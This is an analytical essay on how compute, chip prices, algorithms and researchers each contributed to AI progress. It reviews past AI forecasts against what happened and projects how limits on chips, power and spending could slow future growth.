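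Meta had more chips than almost any other company, but its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in April 2025. Over the following months, Meta paid about $14 billion for a share of the data company Scale AI, put Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI group, and reportedly offered some researchers over $100 million. The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026.

Llama 4 shows that chips alone don't guarantee a leading model. The effect of Meta's hiring is harder to judge, because Meta also nearly doubled its capital spending in 2025, and any company's next model would have gained from another year of published research. The salaries don't show that the new hires made a large difference either. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* explains that small differences in ability can bring very large differences in reward. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at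 the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, and most people can't name the runner who came second. Paying $100 million for a slightly better researcher may be sensible if it makes a billion-dollar training run slightly more likely to succeed.

### Skill and the date of the change

Developer skill explains who built the leading models better than it explains when they appeared. DeepMind and Meta each trained a model at least as large as GPT-3 within two years of its announcement. If OpenAI's engineers had been less capable, another company that wanted to build a similar model could probably have done so within a year or two. The same applies to ChatGPT, since Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but chose not to release it to the public.

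A lack of skill most plausibly delayed generative AI in the years before 2019. In 2015 hardly anyone knew how to train a single model across hundreds of chips for weeks, and the software for it didn't exist. Even a company with the transformer and unlimited money would have needed time to learn, perhaps one or two years judging by how quickly Meta and DeepMind did it, though both could build on other people's work. More researchers might have shortened the wait, but economists disagree about how far extra people can make up for a lack of computing power.

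The number of researchers also had a slower effect through the other factors. Half as many researchers might have found the transformer later, or taken longer to notice that models tolerate 16-bit arithmetic. But once those methods existed and someone was ready to pay for the chips, building GPT-3 would still have taken only a few dozen people.

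## Why estimates of each factor's share disagree

Estimates of how much of AI's progress came from extra computation range from about 30% to 95%. Better evidence would narrow this range but not eliminate it, because when two factors strengthen each other, part of the gain comes from their combination. Researchers have to decide how to divide that part before they can report each factor's share.

### The order of counting

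Suppose training compute rises 1,000-fold over several years, and researchers find a better method in the same period. The method is worth a tenfold increase in compute at the old scale and a 100-fold increase at the new one. Effective compute, the amount the old method would need to get the same result, rises 1,000 × 100 = 100,000-fold, or five powers of ten.

If we count compute first, it gets credit for three of the five, because that is the gain from using the old method with 1,000 times the compute. The new method gets credit for the other two. If we count the method first, it gets credit for only one, the gain it produces at the old scale, and compute gets the remaining four.

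| Order of counting | Compute | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 3 | 2 |
| Method first | 4 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley) | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Compute's share of the same gain is therefore either 60% or 80%. Further measurement could not settle which is right, because the developer got the disputed tenfold gain only by combining both factors.

The Shapley average gives each factor its average contribution over every order in which the factors can be counted. It comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Here it gives compute 70% and the method 30%. With five factors there are 120 orders to average. The shares always add up to the whole, but they come from a rule for splitting credit and don't measure what either factor did alone.

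It also doesn't show what would have happened without one of the factors. The developer would have lost two powers of ten without the method and four without the extra compute. These losses add up to six powers of ten, more than the total gain of five.

The same problem appears in real estimates. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic improvements between 2012 and 2023 produced a gain of about 20-fold for a training run of 10^16 FLOP and 3,360-fold for one of 1.3 × 10^22. Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years, gives a 32-fold gain in a decade, so algorithms improved more slowly than chips at the small scale and far faster at the large one. By these figures, compute accounts for 63% of the growth in effective compute between the two scales if we count it before algorithms, and 87% if we count it after.

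If a method gave the same tenfold gain at every scale, the order in which the method and extra compute were added would not affect the method's contribution to effective compute, but it would still affect the method's contribution to test scores. Suppose a model scores 1.8%, and every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1 to the log-odds of its score. A 1,000-fold increase in compute raises the score to 27%, and a tenfold better method then raises it to 50%, a gain of 23 points from the method. If the method is added first, it raises the score from 1.8% to 4.7%, a gain of about 3 points.

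Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used Shapley values because their formula for image classifiers is not a simple sum. They found that compute explained 30% to 55% of the improvement and that algorithms mattered about as much. Algorithms contributed more in the early years and compute more in the later ones.

### Methods that suit the chips

Some factors achieve very little on their own. If a chip and a method are each useless without the other, whichever we count last gets credit for the whole gain, while the Shapley average credits each with half.

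*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that in much of computing history, research ideas succeeded because they suited the available chips and software, whether or not they were better than their rivals. Researchers had the main parts of a deep image-recognition network by 1989, but ordinary processors ran it badly because all the data had to pass through a single channel between processor and memory, which matrix multiplication quickly filled. Progress came after researchers moved the work to GPUs. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, other researchers did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

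Software was also better suited to other approaches. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers used LISP and Prolog, languages that worked well for writing logical rules but were awkward for neural networks.

Successful methods then influence the design of the next chips. Hooker says that designing a chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, so manufacturers design for methods that customers already use. Capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. They may have been a worse idea, and Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. Deep networks are stronger evidence, because much the same idea struggled on one kind of chip and worked on another.

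The transformer suits GPUs unusually well, so its success is partly due to the chips. The usual measurements can't separate the algorithm's contribution from that of the chips. FlashAttention, for example, computes attention with fewer reads and writes to memory. Gundlach and colleagues note that it saves time and energy without changing the number of FLOP. Its compute-equivalent gain is therefore 1, which means no saving in FLOP. Developers who use it can do more FLOP in a month on the same chips, and a study of training compute would count this as growth in compute, although the cause was a better algorithm.

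### The computation behind new methods

Finding better algorithms also takes computation, because developers have to train models to test their ideas. A larger budget can therefore lead to better algorithms as well as larger models. R&D compute is the computation used for these experiments, not for final training runs or serving users.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. The total for the transformer paper is 4 × 10^19 FLOP, about five times OpenAI's estimate for training the transformer itself.

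Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no FLOP to develop, usually because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and nobody had to train a full model to check the result. Some of these still needed many chips. Microsoft's researchers developed ZeRO, a way of spreading a model's memory across a cluster, on hardware with the peak speed of about 400 V100s. The FLOP used to develop the other innovations rose 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computation per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more.

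These figures don't show that the innovations required so much computation. Barnett finds that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 innovations with no more computation than GPT-2's training run, and the transformer needed far less than that. But the count treats minor refinements the same as the transformer, and it leaves out failed experiments and later tests on larger models. Those later tests may matter most for methods whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's seems to.

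The amounts inside companies are much larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computation for research and training, apart from serving users. The largest known training run of the period was for GPT-4.5, and Epoch estimates that it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. A run near the middle of those ranges would cost about $430 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs of all released models made up 9.6% of the total. The rest, about $4.5 billion, went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and basic research. The amount spent on experiments alone is unknown.

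They found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, where final runs made up 22.6% of spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The OpenAI figure is rough because it rests on investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of 2024. It also measures money, and experiments' share of the FLOP was probably smaller than their share of spending because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs.

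Counting only final training runs can change the answer a lot. GPT-5 used less computation in its final run than GPT-4.5, so a study of final runs would credit the whole improvement to better methods and data. But Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computation in total, once experiments are included. OpenAI's projected spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

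### Whether researchers can replace compute

If a company could have found the same methods with more researchers and fewer experiments, R&D compute was one of several ways to make progress. Otherwise, researchers and compute share the credit.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how far buyers switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages and companies respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, the elasticity is 2. A taxi firm that needs one driver for every car has an elasticity of about zero, since cheaper cars don't let it do without drivers. When the elasticity is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and companies spend a growing share of their budget on whichever gets cheaper. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and that share shrinks.

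Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database, wages from company accounts and job advertisements, and the price of compute from GPU rental rates. They then fitted this equation, where σ is the elasticity:

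log(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that they are strong substitutes. At that value, companies use about six times as much compute per employee when wages double relative to the price of compute.

But a FLOP may be the wrong unit. If new methods must be tested on models close in size to the largest current one, experiments become more expensive as models grow. If a FLOP becomes ten times cheaper while the largest model needs 100 times as many, a full-size experiment costs ten times more. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18.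 Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments can't substitute for each other.

Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute, which can be explained in two ways depending on how the price of compute is measured. The price of a FLOP was falling, so companies seem to have been switching to compute because it was getting cheaper. But a full-size experiment was becoming more expensive, and by that measure they seem to have been paying more for something they couldn't do without.

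Neither estimate is very reliable. Nobody has published yearly figures for research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assume it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This gives every company the same number of full-size experiments in every year. An input that never varies in the data will look like one that companies can't replace, whatever its price. The estimate would still hold if the true ratio was different but constant, but it could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

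The result for plain compute also has problems. With data from 2020 onwards, the elasticity falls to 1.49 and its standard error doubles. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers the elasticity to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute weak complements. If this version of the equation were correct, adding training compute to it shouldn't have changed the elasticity, but the elasticity fell from 2.58 to about zero.

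Other evidence is mixed. Barnett's count suggests that small experiments are enough to discover many methods, but Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Both can be true if small experiments are good for finding ideas and large ones for choosing among them. Researchers could then replace some of their R&D compute, but probably not most of it, by choosing experiments more carefully. Economists have not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says only that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats shortages of researchers, experimental compute and training compute as separate possible bottlenecks.

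### What each published share measures

Much of the disagreement between published shares disappears once we ask what each one is a share of.

| Estimate | Compute's share | What the share is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, logarithmic scale | 58% | Growth in effective compute, 2014–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, Shapley values | 60–95% | Improvement in prediction from one language model to another, 2012–2021 |
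| Erdil and Besiroglu | 30–55% | Improvement in image classifiers |
| Mertens and colleagues, all models | 32% | Differences in exam scores among 809 models, 2022–2025 |
| Mertens and colleagues, best models | 77–88% | The best model's exam score, at the start and end of the same period |

The two figures from Mertens and colleagues measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The 32% is the share of the differences between models that compute explains. If every developer had used the same amount of compute, compute would have explained none of those differences, even though no model could have worked without it. Its share rises to 45% among the major developers' models, because leaving out the small developers removes many of the differences that have other causes. Shared algorithmic progress explains only 3% to 10% of the differences because models released at about the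 same time all benefit from it, but it still cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold in about two years.

Studies of small models give a very different result because they hold the score fixed. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15%, and found that the compute required had fallen 50-fold since January 2023. Because compute fell, its contribution was negative, and everything else accounted for more than the whole gain. Some of that gain came from distillation. An experiment that holds compute fixed, such as the comparison of training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, divides the credit only between data and methods.

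Estimates also differ because they cover different periods. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to estimate that algorithms explain about two fifths of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but only about 5% of the improvement from a 2018 transformer to GPT-2. They think the share fell mainly because spending on compute sped up, since they see no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress. Mertens and colleagues' data start in late 2022, long after the switch to transformers, so their estimate of algorithmic progress can't include the gains from that switch.

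Loss and exam scores also reflect different improvements. Ho and colleagues measure loss, which leaves out most of the benefit of post-training, but exam scores include that benefit. Ho and colleagues also count better data as algorithmic progress, while Mertens and colleagues can assign it to the period, the developer or the individual model.

A factor's share is easier to interpret when comparing two similar models. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, training compute rose 160-fold and algorithms added an estimated 3.7-fold gain, so compute accounts for about 80% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. The order in which the factors are counted probably makes little difference here, because both models are transformers of nearly the same design.

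## How earlier forecasts based on each explanation turned out

Old forecasts test the explanations differently from today's estimates of each factor's share, because the forecasters didn't know how things would turn out. Some based their predictions on cheaper chips and others on growth in training compute. Two analysts expected that growth to become unaffordable, and one prominent critic thought the field lacked essential ideas.

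### The computing power of a brain

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, expected AI to improve as fast as the hardware available to researchers. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that in the 2020s cheap machines would have enough computing power to match a brain.

*Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) estimates the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina. The retina detects about a million edges and movements, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each one, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

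Moravec was about right on hardware. At the chip prices given earlier, 10^14 operations per second cost about $4,000 on an A100 in 2020 and about $1,100 on a GB300 in 2025. A GPU's 16-bit operation does less than an instruction on a 1998 processor, but his forecast was still close for one made more than 20 years ahead.

Moravec's forecast was a poorer guide to AI because it left out the computation needed for training. A machine doing 10^14 operations per second would need about 100 years to train GPT-3, so OpenAI used many chips at once. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about the forecast, Robin Hanson asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one available. If it depended on the typical one, Hanson wrote, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. OpenAI's approach to GPT-3 was a less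 extreme version of this.

Moravec's forecast for human-level AI also moved a long way, from 2010 in his 1988 prediction to 2040 in his 1999 one, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). But his general idea, that AI needed faster computers, has held up better than the main alternative of the 1970s, since nobody has made anything like GPT-3 run on a computer from that decade. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

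The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar method in a 2005 book. In AI Impacts' reconstruction of his argument, $1,000 would buy 10^17 computations per second in the early 2030s, and the world would spend $10^12 a year on computation, adding at least 10^26 computations per second each year. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 computations per second. Kurzweil expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029, and he dated the singularity, a profound disruption of human society by machine intelligence, to 2045.

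Hardware is well behind Kurzweil's schedule. In 2025, $1,000 worth of a GB300 bought about 9 × 10^13 operations per second, less than a thousandth of what he expected for the early 2030s. If performance per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, it will reach that level around 2042. His earlier forecast for 2019 was also too high. The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) compares that forecast with an Apple desktop computer, which fell short by a factor of about 1,000. An A100 is a fairer comparison, but even that cost about 140 times as much per unit of computing power as Kurzweil forecast.

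Kurzweil's 2029 forecast looks much better now that chatbots hold long conversations. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he expected researchers to get there by reverse-engineering the brain. They trained networks to predict text instead, so if the date turns out to be right, it will be in good part by luck.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, corrected Moravec's main omission by estimating the computation needed to train an AI. Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, which she defines in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

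Cotra used several comparisons with biology, or "anchors", to guess how much training compute transformative AI would require. The largest anchor was the estimated total computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution. Cotra gave each anchor a weight, then projected how soon higher spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make that much computation attainable. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* reports a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

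Six years later, the blogger Scott Alexander found in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that Cotra had come close on spending and chip prices but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figures implied that they improved threefold. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. A trillion-fold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

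The low figure came mostly from one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to about two and a half years for transformative AI, expecting slower progress because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Cotra also wrote that this part of the model had received the least thought.

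I would be careful about calling this the error that sank the forecast, though.

Epoch's factor of 3 is disputed, and if Whitfill's ninefold correction is right, Cotra's 30% was closer to the truth. The mistake might then be in the amount of computation required, which *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* calls the hard part of the problem. The forecast also hasn't failed yet. Alexander calls a date in the 2050s implausible because most forecasters now expect this kind of AI sooner, but they could be wrong too.

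In another check, algorithms account for only part of the forecast error. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) put Epoch's growth rates into a successor to Cotra's model, which had predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. The new rates alone moved the date to late 2034. To reach about 2030, Crox also had to assume that the models of 2024 could automate around 2.5% of AI research tasks, a figure supported by little data.

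In August 2022, Cotra had already revised the forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), raising the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moving the median from about 2050 to 2040. The most important reason was that Cotra now thought AI would only need to automate AI research to be transformative, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. Deep learning had also not stalled in the previous two years, and computation per dollar in 2020 had been nearly ten times higher than the report assumed.

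One of Cotra's reasons for caution was that companies had sold surprisingly few useful products based on language models, which Cotra took as some evidence that the models were less impressive than they seemed. That reason became much weaker when OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later. The revision also gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by about 2026. The economy is nowhere near doubling every two and a half years, which is consistent with a forecast of only 10%.

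### The bill for the compute trend

In *AI and Compute* (2022), Lohn and Musser asked how long training compute could keep doubling every 3.4 months (more than 11-fold growth a year), the rate OpenAI had reported in 2018. At Google's TPU rental prices, training a model on this trend would have cost $450 million at the end of 2021, about $13 billion by May 2023 (as much as the search for the Higgs boson), and more than US GDP by June 2026. Even if computation per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027.

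Lohn and Musser also expected chips to run short and become harder to coordinate. They estimated that a single model at the end of 2025 would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it hadn't already.

The old trend had broken by March 2023. If it had continued, the largest model that month would have used about 80 times as much computation as Epoch estimates for GPT-4. Cost probably wasn't the reason. When GPT-3 appeared, a model on the trendline would have cost $9.4 million by Lohn and Musser's figures, which several companies could easily have paid, but GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the computation such a model would have used.

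Lohn and Musser correctly predicted that compute would grow more slowly, but they expected progress to rely more on algorithms and specific applications than on larger training runs. Yet fivefold growth a year proved affordable and was still enough to produce a much larger GPT-4. In a 2024 report, the Washington think tank CNAS judged that private companies could pay for far more growth.

Their estimate of the compute needed to train GPT-4 was close by luck. They assumed a model 100 times the size of GPT-3, with 17.5 trillion parameters, and calculated that training it would take at least 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's estimate for the real GPT-4 is about half that. But their figure implies about 370 billion training tokens under the 6ND rule, while the real model used almost 13 trillion. They had relied on Kaplan's scaling laws, which recommended too little data, and this error happened to offset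 their very high guess about the model's size.

### Marcus's wall

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thought the missing factor was ideas. Nautilus published his case, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, on 10 March 2022. According to *Review 18*, a reader's summary by xanderladd, one of its main points is that language models don't form concepts of what their words mean. Marcus favours combining neural networks with the explicit reasoning of older AI programs.

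The essay's title suggests that progress was about to stall, and in that sense it was wrong. Google's results on competition mathematics came less than four months later, and GPT-4 within about a year. Marcus had already written in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", and he traced that prediction back to 2012.

Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities. That claim is still open, and it is hard to test because people disagree about what counts as scaling. A supporter of Marcus could say that reasoning models and tools are the kind of addition he wanted, while a critic could reply that reasoning models are still neural networks, trained with even more computation.

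Optimists made bad forecasts too. Marcus's essay opens with a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that deep learning would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years. Hinton also said hospitals should stop training radiologists, but six years later deep learning had not replaced any.

### Steinhardt's contest

Most of these forecasts are too vague or too distant to score. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, started a contest with exact questions and short deadlines. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score AI would have reached on each of four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each test.

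The best score on MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, was 6.9% when the forecasts were made. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the result was 50.3% (Steinhardt 2022, *AI Forecasting One Year In*). They had not expected scores to pass 50% until 2025, and even that had seemed too optimistic to Steinhardt. On the MMLU exam, they expected 57% and the result was about 68%. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected, but resistance to images altered to fool the model improved more slowly than predicted.

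The MATH miss was partly bad luck, because Google published its result on the day the question closed. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. But Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the MATH result would very probably have been outside his range anyway. Steinhardt had also paid a well-regarded group, Samotsvety, for a forecast without that limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50% even in 2026.

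Google's system, Minerva, was a large language model trained further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. It wrote out its steps, and Google took the most common answer from many attempts. When the contest began, the only published results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3 without such methods. A commenter on Cotra's update attributed the record scores on MATH and MMLU to simple, mostly familiar techniques combined with massive compute.

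The forecasters probably underrated that combination more than any single factor. Google's PaLM used only about eight times as much computation as GPT-3, so unexpected growth in computation can't explain much of their error. Suitable data and step-by-step answers seem to have mattered more on MATH, but most of the forecasters didn't publish their reasoning, so nobody can be sure what they left out. They may also have ignored the history of similar tests. Another commenter pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication.

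Steinhardt then made forecasts for June 2023 and recorded the reasons in advance. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) checks both. The MATH score reached 69.6%, slightly below Steinhardt's median forecast, and the MMLU score was somewhat above the median forecast for that test. Steinhardt had expected larger models to bring most of the gain on MMLU, and GPT-4 did bring most of it, without special training for the exam. On MATH, the gain came from a better base model and from training on clearly laid-out solutions. Steinhardt had anticipated most of this but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more text.

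This is the best example here of a forecast that was right for roughly the stated reasons, though it covers only two tests and one year. Steinhardt's explanation of the MATH gain is partly guesswork, since OpenAI published so little about GPT-4. The test also soon left little room to measure further progress. Matthew Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, closed in January 2025 with a best score of 94.8%.

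### Experts and superforecasters

A larger tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute from June to October 2022, gave similar results. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, and experts in fields such as AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

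| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, but the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, so they didn't underestimate all technology.

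Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts helped a lot, but the combined forecast still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen. Extending a trend also doesn't require explaining it, so the trend rule can predict well without supporting any of the explanations.

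### How much luck can explain

The four AI outcomes in the table are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because the same few advances raised all the scores. A forecaster who did not expect language models to improve so much in 2022 would probably have gotten all four wrong.

The famous forecasts may also have been right by luck. If five people make independent forecasts, each with a 30% chance of being right by luck, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%. Thousands of others also made predictions about AI, and people remember the ones that came true. One accurate date is therefore very weak evidence for the method behind it.

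It is more useful to check a forecast's intermediate steps than its final date. Moravec's hardware forecast deserves credit because the price of computation fell much as he expected. Kurzweil's 2029 date deserves less credit because the hardware and the path of development both differed from what he predicted. Cotra's model is the most useful of the long-range forecasts, even if its date turns out to be wrong by decades, because it gave separate figures for spending, prices and algorithms that others could later compare with the data.

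## What each explanation implies for future growth

If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms triple what that compute can achieve each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Cotra gave spending, chip prices and algorithms separate growth rates, and the same approach works for forecasting the next few years. Each can slow for its own reasons, so two people who agree on 15-fold growth today can expect very different results by 2030.

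Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips rises about 49% a year. If developers stopped raising their budgets now, training compute would grow at roughly that rate, and a thousandfold increase would take about 17 years instead of just over four. Anyone who thinks larger budgets determined when GPT-3 appeared should therefore expect compute to grow much more slowly once budgets level off.

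### Why training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips for long

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute used to train leading language models grows fivefold. If both trends continue, the share of the world's chips used by the largest training run will double every year. A developer whose largest run uses 5% of its chips this year would need 80% of them for its largest run in four years and more than all of them in five, assuming its stock grows as fast as the world's supply.

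Developers have several ways to postpone this. They could train for longer, but doubling the length of a run every year turns a three-month run into a four-year one by the fourth year, and its methods would be badly out of date by the end. They could also take chips from other users, who use most of the supply according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A developer that tripled its share of the world's chips would gain about 19 months. Or they could move chips from experiments to final training runs, which took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and training budget in 2024, but that might slow the search for better algorithms.

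Epoch AI expects current trends to continue through 2030. Four more years would increase the largest training run's share 16-fold, which is possible if that share is now about 6% or less, or if runs get much longer.

The supply of chips could also grow faster, but spending could not keep up for long. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If chip supply grew fivefold a year and performance per dollar rose 49% a year, spending would have to grow about 3.4-fold a year. It would pass $11 trillion in the second year and reach about $38 trillion in the third, more than the US economy produces in a year. Even the present 2.5-fold growth may not last long, because it would bring spending to about $8 trillion a year after four years, if all capital spending rises in line with spending on chips.

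Power is a limit mainly because it takes time to build. The largest AI data centres now use nearly a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and Epoch AI finds that a site of that size takes about two years to build. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028, so the computing power of the largest known site is growing about 2.2-fold a year. If training runs grew fivefold a year, a run that fills a one-gigawatt site today would need 25 gigawatts in two years, unless chips used less power for the same work or the run lasted longer. Developers can divide a run among several sites, but the links between them are slow.

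Memory could run short even if power doesn't. AI chips need stacked, high-bandwidth memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and a new memory factory takes years to build. Better software can reduce the need for memory somewhat. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a 2019 method that reduces the memory a transformer needs for attention. Researchers first tested it mostly on small models, where memory wasn't a problem, so its advantage became clear only as models grew.

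### A scenario in which compute growth halves

If the growth of training compute falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, the current growth in chip supply, the effect depends on how fast algorithms improve. The table shows the results under three assumptions, which are illustrations rather than predictions. The ninefold gain in the last row is arbitrary and means that algorithms improve as much in one year as they used to in two.

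| Assumption | Training compute, per year | Algorithmic gain, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time for a 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present trends continue | 5× | 3× | 15× | 2.6 years |
| Compute slows but algorithms don't | 2.5× | 3× | 7.5× | 3.4 years |
| Algorithms slow down with compute | 2.5× | 1.9× | 4.7× | 4.5 years |
| Automated research speeds up algorithms | 2.5× | 9× | 22.5× | 2.2 years |

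The third row is based on the assumption that algorithmic gains depend on compute growth. On a logarithmic scale, 2.5-fold growth is 57% of fivefold growth (log 2.5 ÷ log 5), so the yearly algorithmic gain falls from threefold to about 1.9-fold (3^0.57). This could happen because researchers have less compute for experiments, or because improvements like the transformer stop gaining value when training runs stop getting larger.

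The assumed threefold yearly improvement in algorithms matters too, because a chip shortage would slow progress more if algorithms contribute less. Estimates of that contribution vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach measured only a 30-fold gain on a smaller model over about the same period. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, halving compute growth slows the growth of effective compute by 26% on a logarithmic scale. The slowdown is 41% if they improve only 1.1-fold a year, as Whitfill's correction suggests, and 18% at the tenfold rate guessed in Epoch AI's newsletter.

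### Longer tasks and slower compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue for something close to the third row. They treat METR's time horizon as a product of training compute and algorithms, and assume that investment in compute also produces better algorithms. Both time horizons and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Under these assumptions, the growth of time horizons must be proportional to the growth of compute.

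Slower compute growth can delay a forecast by years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) extrapolated from o1, which had a time horizon of 39 minutes. At the past doubling time of 218 days, eight doublings would bring the horizon to a working month in 4.8 years. If compute growth had instead dropped from fivefold to 2.5-fold when o1 came out, Whitfill and colleagues' rule would lengthen the doubling time to about 383 days, and eight doublings would take 8.4 years. Their own forecast, which uses OpenAI's projection of its future compute and a stricter standard of 80% reliability, puts one-month tasks seven years later than simple extrapolation does.

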